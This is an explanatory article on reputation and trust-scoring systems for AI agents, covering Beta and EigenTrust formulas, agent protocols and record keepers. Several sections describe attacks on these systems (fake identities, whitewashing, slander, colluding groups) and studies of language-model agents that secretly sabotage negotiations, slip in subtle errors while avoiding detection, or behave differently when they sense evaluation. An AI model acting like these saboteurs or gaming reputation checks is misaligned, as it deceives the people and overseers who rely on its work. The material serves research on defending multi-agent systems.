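# Reputation and credit systems for AI agents: who computes and holds the trust records

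## What is a trust record for an AI agent, and who can keep it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, services and other programs. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents have begun to pay other agents, including some that strangers built and operate, to do parts of their work. A trust record is the stored evidence of an agent's past behaviour, together with any score derived from it. The record keeper computes, publishes or stores such records, and the relying party uses them to make decisions. Credit bureaus keep comparable records on borrowers, and online marketplaces keep them on sellers. With agents, a program may be both the subject of the record and its reader.

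Suppose a small importer needs a forty-page Portuguese supply contract translated into English by evening and leaves the purchase to its buying agent. Three translation agents offer to do it. Agent A is the cheapest and has completed several thousand jobs, nearly all of them one-paragraph product descriptions. Agent B charges three times as much and has completed forty jobs, most of them legal documents. Agent C went online last week and has no history. The buying agent has never used any of them.

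The importer's choice is hard because nobody there reads Portuguese. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand tasks to one another, points out that the need for trust depends on how easily the buyer can check the result. A test suite can check code, so a buyer can let an unknown agent write it. A task that is hard to check, such as translating a contract, calls for either a highly trustworthy agent or expensive supervision, and the importer would rather not pay a second translator.

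### From evidence to decision

A record goes through five steps before it can affect the importer's choice. Earlier customers, or software monitoring on their behalf, collect evidence about each job. Someone uses a formula to combine the evidence into a score. Someone publishes the score, and someone stores the record. Finally, the buying agent reads what it can find and decides. One party can do all five steps, but current systems divide them among several parties.

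Cairn, described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026), is a working example. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it. Afterwards it submits a rating between 0 and 1, which it picks by comparing what happened with written descriptions of each level. The rating has a weight of 1.0 if the rater used the thing directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the team wrote an add-on that automates this step. A small judge model reads the tool call and an excerpt of the result, then writes the rating. Cairn's server keeps every rating in its log. It computes a score and a confidence figure and gives both to anyone who asks, and the caller decides how to use them. An entity that nobody has rated gets a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, which the caller should read as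 a lack of evidence, not a middling grade.

Cairn is live but small. Its log held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources when the team tested its search function. In a separate trial, a judge model rated comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Neither set of records covers the kind of paid work the importer is buying. Cairn therefore shows that the five steps can run, but not whether the scores would help the importer choose a good contractor.

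In Cairn, the agents that use a service collect the evidence and make the decision, while one operator does the scoring, publishing and storing. Under ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on public blockchains, clients write the feedback, the blockchain stores it, and users, agents or separate scoring services draw their own conclusions from it (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). *AgentReputation* (2026), an architectural blueprint, would separate task execution, reputation services and storage so that each can change without the others.

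The rated agent can hold some of the evidence itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a customer, after checking the work, issue the agent a signed receipt certifying that it finished a given task on a given date to a given specification. The receipt would also be recorded in a permanent log, which matters because an agent that holds its own receipts has no reason to show anyone its failures.

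When a score is wrong, it helps to know who controls each step, because a different party would have to fix each kind of error. Suppose Agent B's score is lower than its work deserves. A rival posing as a customer may have filed false complaints, which is a fault in the collection of evidence. The formula may count a clumsy phrase in a menu as heavily as a missing clause in a contract. Or the buying agent may be using a score it saved some days ago. Chard and colleagues found that a reader with a saved copy of a Cairn score sees no change until the next rating comes in, even though the live score keeps drifting.

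### Reputation, trust and two kinds of credit

Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that the delegator (here, the buyer) sets depending on the context. They also describe trust as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent will do the task as intended. The two descriptions are consistent if the buyer forms a belief and then compares it with the threshold for the task. Agent A might have the best reputation of the three translators and still fall below the threshold for a contract, while easily meeting the one for a restaurant menu. Two buyers can also read the same record correctly and reach opposite decisions.

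A record can also mislead even if every entry is true. The same paper warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and Agent A may have done this unintentionally with its thousands of product descriptions. One remedy the paper offers is to replace the single number with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. Its example is a credential for translating legal documents, issued by a reputable consortium. The importer's agent could then consider only agents with that credential, and Agent A's volume of work would not help it. Another option is to score both an agent's results and how it works, for instance how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety procedures.

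"Credit" has two meanings for AI agents, and a trust record can inform both. Contribution credit is the share of a joint result that someone attributes to one agent. If Agent B hires a terminology agent to check the legal vocabulary and the contract comes out well, somebody has to decide how much of the success to record for each agent. Financial credit is the amount of money or value that others will risk on an agent before it delivers. The importer extends financial credit when it pays half the price in advance. Mistakes in one kind of credit can cause mistakes in the other. For example, an agent that gets contribution credit for a partner's work may later receive larger advances than it merits. It may also get more freedom to act, since Tomašev and colleagues would let reputation loosen the limits on what an agent may do.

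### Attacks and safeguards

Anyone who profits from a good score has a motive to fake one. In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many false identities to sway a system. For example, Agent A's owner could create two hundred fake customers who each leave a glowing rating. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. If Agent C has an empty record, it may be an honest newcomer or a translator that did terrible work last month under another name. Tomašev and colleagues add reputation sabotage, in which a buyer commissions real work and then falsely reports that it failed, to drive a competitor out of the market.

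The usual safeguards each cover part of this. An attestation is a signed statement by one party about another's identity, software or conduct. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be untrue. In a hardware attestation, a protected area of a processor certifies that particular code ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what blockchain tools and AI can do for each other, notes that a buyer cannot tell from the certificate alone whether the code is any good, and that a firm with proprietary code will not want to show it.

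An append-only log accepts new entries, but nobody can alter or remove an old one without detection. It does not stop someone from recording a lie in the first place.

A stake is a deposit that an agent posts in advance, and slashing means the agent forfeits it after proven misconduct. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues sketch, the translator's deposit sits in escrow, and the work counts as accepted unless the buyer objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it. A stake makes up for a weakness of every trust record. As Allen and colleagues describe it, reputation is based on past conduct, so by the time an agent has earned a bad one, the harm has happened. A deposit is at risk from the first job, and even Agent C could post one.

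### What agent protocols already supply

Agents from different makers can already find one another, exchange work and pay. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the version frozen in March 2026 to four objects. An agent card states who an agent is, what it can do and where to reach it. A task is the unit of work, with a state such as "working" or "completed". Messages pass between the agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. The Agentic AI Foundation has housed both protocols since August 2026. A2A treats the agent on the other end as opaque, so the importer's agent would get the translator's card and the job's progress, but no information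 about the translator's model, memory or tools.

A stranger looking for reassurance would naturally check the card, but the translator's own side wrote it. Allen and colleagues call such cards self-claims and ask who vouches for them. Tomašev and colleagues observed that A2A accepts a task as finished once the other agent marks it complete, with no standard place to attach proof, and that MCP has no built-in reputation mechanism. They wrote before version 1.0 of A2A was finalized. Still, none of the four objects Ghumare describes holds other customers' experience of an agent.

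x402 deals with payment. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security study of the protocol, and built it on status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. The exchange is short. The translation agent's server answers a request with code 402 and its terms, including the amount, the payee and the token it wants. The buying agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server, or an intermediary known as a facilitator, verifies and settles the payment, as *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) sets out. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to look after x402 in July, with 40 member organisations that include Visa, Mastercard and Google, and says that the protocol supports payment types from ordinary cards to stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a value pegged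 to a currency. All this can establish that the importer paid. It cannot establish that clause 14 means in English what it meant in Portuguese.

Tomašev and colleagues find the same gap in AP2, a protocol in which a principal signs a mandate that lets an agent spend money on the principal's behalf. The mandate can cap the loss from a bad translator, but AP2 cannot check the quality of the work and has no escrow to hold the money until someone has checked it.

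Identity systems do not fill the gap either. Chard and colleagues point out that registries and code signing check software when its maker publishes it, and that the certificates behind secure websites establish who operates a service but not how well it performs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that A2A and MCP specify how parties communicate but leave decisions about whether to trust them to the applications built on top.

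Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, argues that agentic AI lacks ordinary, transparent institutions that test software for users who will never test it themselves. He cites researchers who found that between 12 and 20 per cent of the add-on skills in repositories around OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent, were malicious. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which offers a registry of this general kind, so he has an interest in the argument. But the count of malicious skills comes from other researchers, and it supports his view that users need some protection.

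### Three kinds of record keeper

A coordinating agent assigns work to other agents and judges the results, so it builds up a trust record as it works. If the importer used a coordinating agent with a pool of translators, that agent would see every job, deadline and complaint in the pool. Tomašev and colleagues describe a central delegator with this global view of tasks, capabilities and progress. They also call it fragile, because it is a single point of failure and one agent can track only so much.

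A rating body takes no part in the transaction. It computes scores for others to use, and often signs them so that readers can tell where they came from. Technical documents call it an issuer or a trust provider. Cairn's operator roughly fits this description. Riley's Data Trust Registry fits less closely, because its questions are more about the organisation behind a piece of software, its privacy policy and its security methods than about the outcome of particular jobs.

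The operators of a ledger, such as a public blockchain, store entries under rules that the software fixes in advance.

A record keeper has four powers over an agent: it can choose the evidence, set the formula, withhold a record, or exclude the agent altogether. If the keeper counts only finished jobs, a translation agent that abandons difficult ones will look flawless. The formula can matter as much as the evidence. Cairn halves the weight of a rating every three days, which suits web services that break and recover, but under that rule a translation agent that did excellent work in spring and had few jobs in summer would look like a newcomer by autumn.

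A service can withhold records through a default setting, without any ill will. When an agent asks Cairn for recommendations, the service leaves out everything with a confidence below 0.3. Under the published settings, a translator with two full-weight ratings from this morning would have a confidence of 0.4 and would drop off the list in just under two days unless somebody rated it again. Its score would still be available to anyone who asked for it by name, but a buyer that had never heard of the translator would not know to ask.

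Exclusion is easiest for a coordinating agent, which can stop calling a translator without announcing it and perhaps without recording a reason. A rating body can refuse to list an agent or control who submits ratings, as Cairn's operator does by requiring a key. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework with harsher consequences, in which a sudden drop in an agent's reputation would immediately cancel its access permissions all along the chain of delegation. Whoever computes the score could then shut an agent out of work in progress.

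A public ledger takes some of these powers away from any single party. In ERC-8004, for example, a client can mark its feedback as revoked but cannot delete it. But a buyer on a deadline won't read several thousand raw entries, so someone has to filter and score them. Allen and colleagues observe that many of the ways to make a reputation system practical amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undermines the claim that the system can do without them.

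## How is a score computed from past behaviour?

The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well. It is easy to manipulate, and it misleads even when nobody manipulates it, because a translator with one good job out of one ranks above a translator with 98 good jobs out of 100. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a small correction for online commerce. Cairn and several recent designs for agents built on language models use versions of its formula.

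### The Beta method

Count an agent's good outcomes as r and its bad ones as s. Its expected score is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an agent with no history scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds at 8 of 10 jobs scores 9/12, or 0.75, and one that succeeds at 80 of 100 scores 81/102, or 0.79. Both agents have a success rate of 0.80, and the score gets closer to that rate as the number of jobs grows.

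The method is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The score is the average of that curve and doesn't reflect its width, so records of very different lengths can have the same score. Two good jobs out of two, eight out of ten and 74 out of 98 all score 0.75. Cairn's confidence figure accounts for this difference. Chard and colleagues calculate it as n/(n + 3), where n is the total weight of the ratings after fading, and pull the published score towards 0.5 when confidence is low. If none of the ratings had faded, the three published scores would be 0.60, 0.69 and 0.74.

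A customer who is half satisfied with a contract can add 0.5 to both the good and the bad count. Ratings from different customers are added together, which assumes they are independent. That assumption is less safe for AI agents than for shoppers. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for how agents could jointly maintain a knowledge base, notes that agents running on the same language model do not give independent judgements. Forty good ratings from customers whose agents all share one model may therefore be much weaker evidence than forty independent ratings.

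### Forgetting old evidence

The basic formula assumes that an agent's success rate never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. An agent could therefore do good work until it had a high score, then keep benefiting from that score long after its work got worse. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The record keeper multiplies the old counts by this factor before adding each new rating. With a factor of 1, old ratings keep their full weight, while with a factor of 0.9, a rating loses about two-thirds of its weight after ten more have arrived.

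Jøsang and Ismail illustrate this with an agent that gets 25 perfect ratings and then 25 terrible ones. Their formula gives these expected scores:

| Ratings so far | No forgetting | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 good | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 25 good, then 5 bad | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 25 good, then 7 bad | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 25 good, then 25 bad | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Without forgetting, the agent has to fail 26 customers in a row before its score falls below 0.5, but with a forgetting factor of 0.9 it has to fail only seven.

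Discounting old ratings means that the record keeper throws away good evidence too. At a factor of 0.9, an agent's entire past can never weigh more than ten ratings, so no score can rise above 0.92. A translator with a thousand flawless contracts would have almost the same score as one with 25. At a factor of 0, only the latest rating counts, and the best possible score is 0.67.

Designers must also decide what happens to an agent's score when it stops working. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, old ratings fade only when new ones arrive, so an idle agent keeps its score indefinitely. Cairn's ratings fade with time, so an idle agent's score drifts back towards 0.5. Johnson shrinks the good and bad counts in the same proportion, which leaves the score unchanged but lets the next rating move it more. Suppose Agent B, the legal translator, has 36 good ratings and four bad ones, all fresh, and then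 gets no work for nine days. Its score would stay at 0.88 under Jøsang and Ismail's rule or Johnson's, but would fall from 0.85 to 0.68 in Cairn.

Forgetting old ratings can also let a bad agent regain trust. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answer correctly for a while and then always answer wrongly. Cairn's formula caught 95 per cent of them before the simulation ended. But once an agent had a low score, others mostly stopped calling it, so its bad ratings faded with few new ones to replace them, and its score slowly rose. Other agents then tried it again, got wrong answers, and marked it down again.

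### Giving some raters more weight

In the calculation so far, every customer's rating counts equally. Jøsang and Ismail include an option to discount each rating based on the rater's own record. Under their formula, a perfect rating from someone with three good ratings and no bad ones counts as half a rating. A perfect rating from someone with a thousand good ones counts almost in full, and one from someone with no record counts for nothing. If Agent A's owner created two hundred new fake customers, their ratings would therefore have no effect. The owner could avoid this by having the fake customers rate each other first.

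*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to score participants in file-sharing networks, where malicious users were handing out decoy files. Each participant rates every other by subtracting its bad experiences with them from its good ones and replacing any negative result with zero. It then divides these ratings by their total so that they add up to 1, which prevents it from boosting a friend with an arbitrarily high rating. A participant's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's score. Because the raters' scores also depend on other raters, the calculation is repeated until the scores settle.

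Kamvar and colleagues explain the result with a random walk. Imagine a visitor who moves from agent to agent, choosing each next stop according to the ratings given by the current one. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends there in the long run. Two agents that rate only each other are a trap, because a visitor who reaches them never leaves. EigenTrust's way out is to name some agents as trustworthy in advance, and to send the visitor back to one of them at random intervals:

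t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

The list t holds every agent's score. C is the table of ratings, and Cᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so that each agent's row lists the ratings it received. The list p gives each pre-trusted agent's share of the advance trust, and a is the chance that the visitor returns to one of these agents at each step.

Take four agents, W, X, Y and Z. Only W is pre-trusted. W rates only X. X gives 0.9 of its trust to W and 0.1 to Y. Y and Z rate only each other. If a is 0.2, the formula becomes four small equations:

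- W = 0.8 × 0.9X + 0.2
- X = 0.8W
- Y = 0.8 × (0.1X + Z)
- Z = 0.8Y

The solution is about 0.47 for W, 0.38 for X, 0.08 for Y and 0.07 for Z. If a is 0 instead, advance trust plays no part. Each time the visitor goes from W to X and onwards, it then has a one in ten chance of ending up at Y, from which it can't return to W or X. After seven rounds the visitor is more likely to be at Y or Z than at W or X, and eventually Y and Z absorb the entire score with only one modest rating from an honest agent.

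The choice of pre-trusted agents matters just as much. The ratings are identical in every row of this table:

| Who gets advance trust | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W alone (a = 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Nobody (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four equally (a = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Y alone (a = 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Whoever picks the pre-trusted peers therefore has authority over the result. Trusting everyone equally is not a good alternative, because it ranks the pair that praise only each other first. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and warn that none of them may belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and leave better selection methods to later research. Johnson, who combines EigenTrust with the Beta method, gives agents endorsed by an administrator as an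 example of pre-trusted agents.

Outsiders can find it hard to see who has this authority. Kamvar and colleagues point out that only the pre-trusted peers need to know who they are, and in their simulations those peers rarely had the highest scores. They also have several peers in the network calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. This guards against a peer that reports a false total, but not against a bad choice of p.

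In simulations, EigenTrust worked well against crude attacks. When 40 per cent of peers were malicious and vouched for one another, the scores cut the share of fake downloads from about 87 per cent to about 10 per cent, much of which came from honest peers' mistakes. Subtler attacks were more effective. In another simulation, malicious peers made up only about a quarter of the network but raised the share of fakes to 28 per cent by supplying good files half the time. Attackers could also split into two groups, one that supplied only good files and used the standing it earned to vouch for the other, which supplied only fakes. For every 500 good files they supplied, they got about 5,000 fakes into circulation, twice as many as when each attacker mixed good and bad files.

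Kamvar and colleagues also say that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests. The importer has a similar worry, because a translator that gets 99 clauses right but reverses the meaning of the liability clause would have an excellent average score.

EigenTrust scores are harder to interpret than Beta scores because they show only how agents compare with each other. X's score of 0.38 does not mean that X succeeds 38 per cent of the time. A Beta score estimates an agent's success rate, and in Cairn's simulations the final scores of unreliable agents were within 0.017 of their true success rates on average.

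### One number for many kinds of work

Both methods produce a single number, which a buyer can easily use for a job it does not fit. Tomašev and colleagues list several properties that vary from task to task, including how easy the work is to check, how much damage a failure would do and whether anyone can undo it. Their example of the last is drafting an email compared with sending one. An agent's good record on drafts, which its principal could still correct, is little evidence of how it behaves when it sends emails itself.

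*AgentReputation*, the architectural blueprint for agent marketplaces, gives an example. A marketplace needs an agent to audit a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, confirmed by automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent and 30 security audits at 85 per cent, with the audits checked by human experts. If each agent's work is combined into one Beta score, the first agent ranks higher, by about 0.92 to 0.86, even though it has hardly any record in security.

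The blueprint bases scores on verification regimes and reputation cards. A verification regime specifies what a verifier must check, by what method, and what counts as a pass. Its strength depends on how much the check reveals and how hard it is to fool. Automated tests rank above a static scan of the code, and a hostile review by experts ranks above both. Each agent has a separate reputation card for each kind of work. Its score for a security job depends only on its security card, where recent and strongly verified results count for more. In the example, the debugger has ten security tasks on its card, but only automated scanners checked them. The system would either turn the debugger down or demand a larger deposit, and would favour the rival, which has 30 expert-checked audits.

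Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice, and *AgentReputation* is a conceptual framework that reports no test. It leaves hard problems open, including how to measure the strength of a check and how to describe regimes in a standard form that software can read. Human experts disagree with each other, and a verifier might collude with the agent it checks. The blueprint suggests assigning verifiers at random and having a second one repeat the check on important jobs.

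Separate cards split the evidence. Agent B's forty jobs are a reasonable record, but dividing them among contracts, patents, court filings and correspondence might leave only a handful on each card, and an established agent would be almost a newcomer in most kinds of work. As a compromise, *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a list of numbers that represents its reputation across topics, and compares that list with the wording of a buyer's request, so that work on related topics can also count. The paper reports that four classes of attack each lowered the accuracy of the top five search results by no more than four percentage points. The risk is that the method will treat two topics as close when they require quite different skills.

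### Taking only easy jobs

The Beta method counts an easy job the same as a hard one, which favours Agent A. If Agent A has written 3,000 product descriptions and 2,970 customers were happy, its Beta score is 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Agent B, which has 36 good jobs out of 40.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each rating by the value of the transaction, so that sellers can't build a reputation on trivial sales. They had in mind a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other.

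Weighting by value helps less against Agent A. If a product description costs a hundredth as much as a contract, each rating for one might count as 0.01. Agent A's score then falls only to 0.96, which is still higher than Agent B's. With 300 descriptions instead of 3,000, it would have fallen to 0.79. Weighting makes each easy job count for less, but an agent can compensate by doing more of them, and its success rate still reflects only how it performs on easy jobs.

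If each skill had its own card, like a credential, Agent A's product descriptions would not count towards its record in other skills. But an agent could still fill its legal translation card by translating standard confidentiality agreements and turning down anything unusual. The strength of a check would not reveal this, because it measures how hard the check is to fool, not how hard the job was. The record keeper would also have to record each job's difficulty, or at least which jobs the agent refused.

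### Unfair complaints

A single false rating does limited damage under the Beta method. In Cairn, one rating of zero lowers the published score of an agent with no history from 0.5 to 0.458. Coordinated false ratings can do much more. Chard and colleagues simulated slanderers that gave every other agent a zero. The system flagged almost no honest agents as untrustworthy while the slanderers were a clear minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the slanderers' share approached half.

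An agent's score depends on the balance of ratings it has received, so specialists are easier to attack than high-volume sellers. Forty false complaints would lower Agent B's Beta score from 0.88 to 0.45, but Agent A's only from 0.99 to 0.98.

EigenTrust limits slander by turning negative totals into zeros. An agent that wants to harm Agent B's score can only give it no trust, just as an agent that has never dealt with B would. This also erases genuine warnings, and Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings do not distinguish between a peer that someone has never dealt with and one that treated them badly.

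A third option is to track who gives honest ratings. EigenTrust assumes that participants who supply good files also tend to report honestly, and the attack by two cooperating groups worked because that assumption failed. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two qualities. Each agent keeps one Beta rating of a peer's work, another of the peer's reliability as a reporter, and a third that combines its own experience with what others report. A monitoring program, which may itself be a language model, supplies the first-hand evidence by checking each message from the peer and marking it 1 or 0.

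A system that scores reporters needs something to compare their reports with. Johnson's protocol uses the final decision and lowers the reputation of any agent that voted against it. This discourages careless and malicious votes, but it also penalises an agent that was right when the majority was wrong. If most of the voters run on the same model, they may well make the same mistake.

### Agents with no history

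A scoring method has to give newcomers a score before they have any history. The Beta method gives them 0.5, which is higher than the score of an agent with a poor record, so that agent gains by coming back under a new name (whitewashing). EigenTrust gives newcomers zero unless they are pre-trusted, which removes this incentive but may prevent an honest newcomer from ever getting a first job.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest peers in which everyone downloaded from the most trusted peer available. One peer ended up handling nearly all the downloads, and it was a different peer in each run, so an early lead mattered more than merit. The load evened out when they made each peer's chance of selection proportional to its score and reserved 10 per cent of choices for peers with a score of zero. They also describe a weakness in the reserved share. An attacker with thousands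 of new identities can take up almost all of it, spread fake files without risking any reputation, and crowd out the honest newcomers.

Refusing to deal with anyone unproven is no safer, because it can stop the system from detecting liars. Chard and colleagues compared ways of choosing a partner in a network that contained liars, and scored detection on a scale where 1 means the system caught every liar and accused nobody wrongly. Random choice scored 1.00, and choice in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. A strict filter, which allowed only partners with a decent score and some confidence in that score, scored 0.07. Under the filter, nobody used the low-rated agents, so there were no new ratings to expose the liars. For the scores to stay accurate, some buyers have to take a chance on doubtful agents, but each buyer would prefer that others take the risk.

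Other designs give newcomers less risky work. In Johnson's protocol, newcomers have the minimum voting weight and cannot review others' work, and their contributions go into a separate queue for closer scrutiny. *AgentReputation* lists larger deposits, restricted trial tasks and demonstrations, and says the right balance must still be found by experiment. Demonstrations may be less informative for AI agents than for human applicants. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models could tell when they were being evaluated, so Agent C might work more carefully on the sample contract than on the importer's.

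### Tests on language-model agents

A language model can affect a score at two points, by supplying the ratings and by acting on the result. In Cairn's Moltbook trial, a judge model supplied the ratings. From about three comments per agent, it put 73 per cent of the agents above 0.65 and 10 per cent below 0.35, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the platform's upvotes. A second judge model re-rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.85), though less so on comments of middling quality. Chard and colleagues take this as evidence that popularity reveals little about trustworthiness. The results are good evidence that the judges measured something other than popularity, but it is less clear that they measured trustworthiness, because two language models can make the same mistakes and nobody checked the ratings against later behaviour.

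Johnson's evidence comes from a simulation in which 100 agents, showing seven patterns of behaviour between them, vote on what to admit to a knowledge base. Under moderately hostile conditions, 82.6 per cent of what the full protocol accepted was sound, compared with 79.1 per cent under simple majority voting. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 percentage points of this precision, and for 6.9 under harsher conditions. Keeping votes secret until every agent had committed to one contributed more, at over eight points.

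Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had language models use the Beta method to score each other. Five agents negotiated over a project, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent was secretly trying to prevent any deal. The same five negotiated 20 times, carrying over only a private trust score for each of the others. With the Beta method, the model read the transcript and counted each party's good and bad acts, and a program computed the score from those counts with a forgetting factor of 0.9. For comparison, other agents scored their counterparts using a fixed list of criteria or criteria of their own.

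The Beta method was the most dependable of the three. In the main set of negotiations, it ranked the saboteur below every honest party in 89.5 to 95.4 per cent of assessments. Free judgement reached about 98 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell to 75 per cent with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The fixed criteria worked better with Grok than with Gemini. The Beta method, in which the model gathers the evidence and a formula computes the score, is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows which method suits a model.

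The scores were less reassuring than the rankings. Honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, because the agents recorded far less bad behaviour than good. A newcomer also gets a score of around 0.5, so a buyer who saw the saboteur's score without the others for comparison or a measure of confidence could mistake the saboteur for a newcomer.

Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself lead to more deals. No scoring method significantly raised the rate of agreement when agents received the scores without advice on using them. In a second set of negotiations, Grok agents reached a deal 45.5 per cent of the time with no trust scores, 35.5 per cent with Beta scores alone, and 68.5 per cent with Beta scores and instructions on how to use them. Random scores with the same instructions gave 55.5 per cent, so the instructions alone did not account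 for the whole increase. The instructions did not significantly help Gemini agents. Some agents drew the wrong conclusion from a correct score. They expected the saboteur to reject a proposal, assumed it would fail and voted against it too, although it could have passed without the saboteur's vote.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on two lightweight models, partly because some other models agreed so often without trust scores that there was little left to improve. Their agents also relied only on their own experience, never on strangers' ratings, so the experiment tests the Beta formula on language models but not its resistance to false reports.

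## What happens when a coordinating agent scores the agents it directs?

Each negotiator in Sarker and colleagues' experiment scored the others from what it had seen itself. A coordinating agent also scores from direct experience, but its scores affect what a whole team does next. Once the importer's coordinator has judged its translators' work on one contract and updated their scores, it can use those scores to decide who gets the next contract. If several translators have worked on the same clause, it can also give more weight to the version from the translator with the best score.

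### Weighting answers by credibility

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested the first use on teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors into their answers without being detected. All five received the same question, and in most of the tests they could read some of each other's answers and revise their own. A coordinator, itself a language model, then combined the answers into one. It could see each agent's credibility score, which ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5.

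After each question, a separate and stronger judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1. The judge also read the log of the discussion and estimated each agent's contribution, meaning how much it had influenced the final answer, for better or worse. The published rule for updating a score is:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The learning rate, η, sets how fast scores change. If η is 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4 rises to 0.52 after a perfect team answer and falls to 0.48 after a completely wrong one. An agent with a contribution of 0 keeps its score either way. The agents never see these numbers, so they cannot easily adjust their behavior to raise their scores.

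Two worked examples in the appendix do not follow this rule. In both, the team's answer was wrong, so no score should have risen, but some did. The figures fit a variant that first subtracts the average contribution (0.2 in a team of five), with η at about 0.1. It raises the score of an agent that contributes less than average when the team fails and lowers it when the team succeeds. The judge can also assign blame imprecisely. In one example, an agent that had given the eventual wrong answer at every step kept the highest score in the team because the judge rated its contribution as exactly average.

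The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the agents were linked at random, without and with credibility scores. The "without" figures are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| Task | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 39.5 → 47.5 | 6 → 12 | 65 → 75.5 |
| Multiple-choice maths and statistics | 20.5 → 35.5 | 12 → 21 | 17.5 → 43 |
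| Open-ended research questions | 1 → 52 | 72 → 86 | 42 → 59 |

The scores helped in every cell, although the largest gain was from a suspiciously low baseline of 1 per cent. In another arrangement, where each agent spoke only to its neighbours in a chain, the scores lowered Mistral's accuracy on research questions from 84 to 77 per cent. The number of hostile agents made surprisingly little difference. With one to four of them in the team, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed within two points of 31 per cent when the coordinator used scores, and never rose above 24 per cent when it didn't.

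These comparisons are with a coordinator that had no scores, which is a weak baseline. On the school maths problems, simple majority voting beat the credibility scores, even though most of the voters were hostile. Some hostile agents had switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that these agents were either trying to avoid detection or had been persuaded, and warn that real attackers may be harder to persuade. They chose small models because larger ones resist hostile teammates better, so a team of stronger models may benefit less from the scores.

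The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on the school maths problems fell by 54 per cent. On a coding test, GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to code that did not work, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. A single Llama agent solved 32 per cent of those problems before talking to the others, while the full team with credibility scores solved between 12 and 16 per cent. A better judge might have fixed this, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that good could perhaps do the task itself. The importer's coordinator would have a harder job than this judge, since it would have no reference translation.

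### Checking the answer as well as the record

A score based on past work cannot show that an agent has just turned hostile. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents looking for the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, but three hostile agents with excellent records all give the same wrong one. If the three have accumulated enough voting weight, they win.

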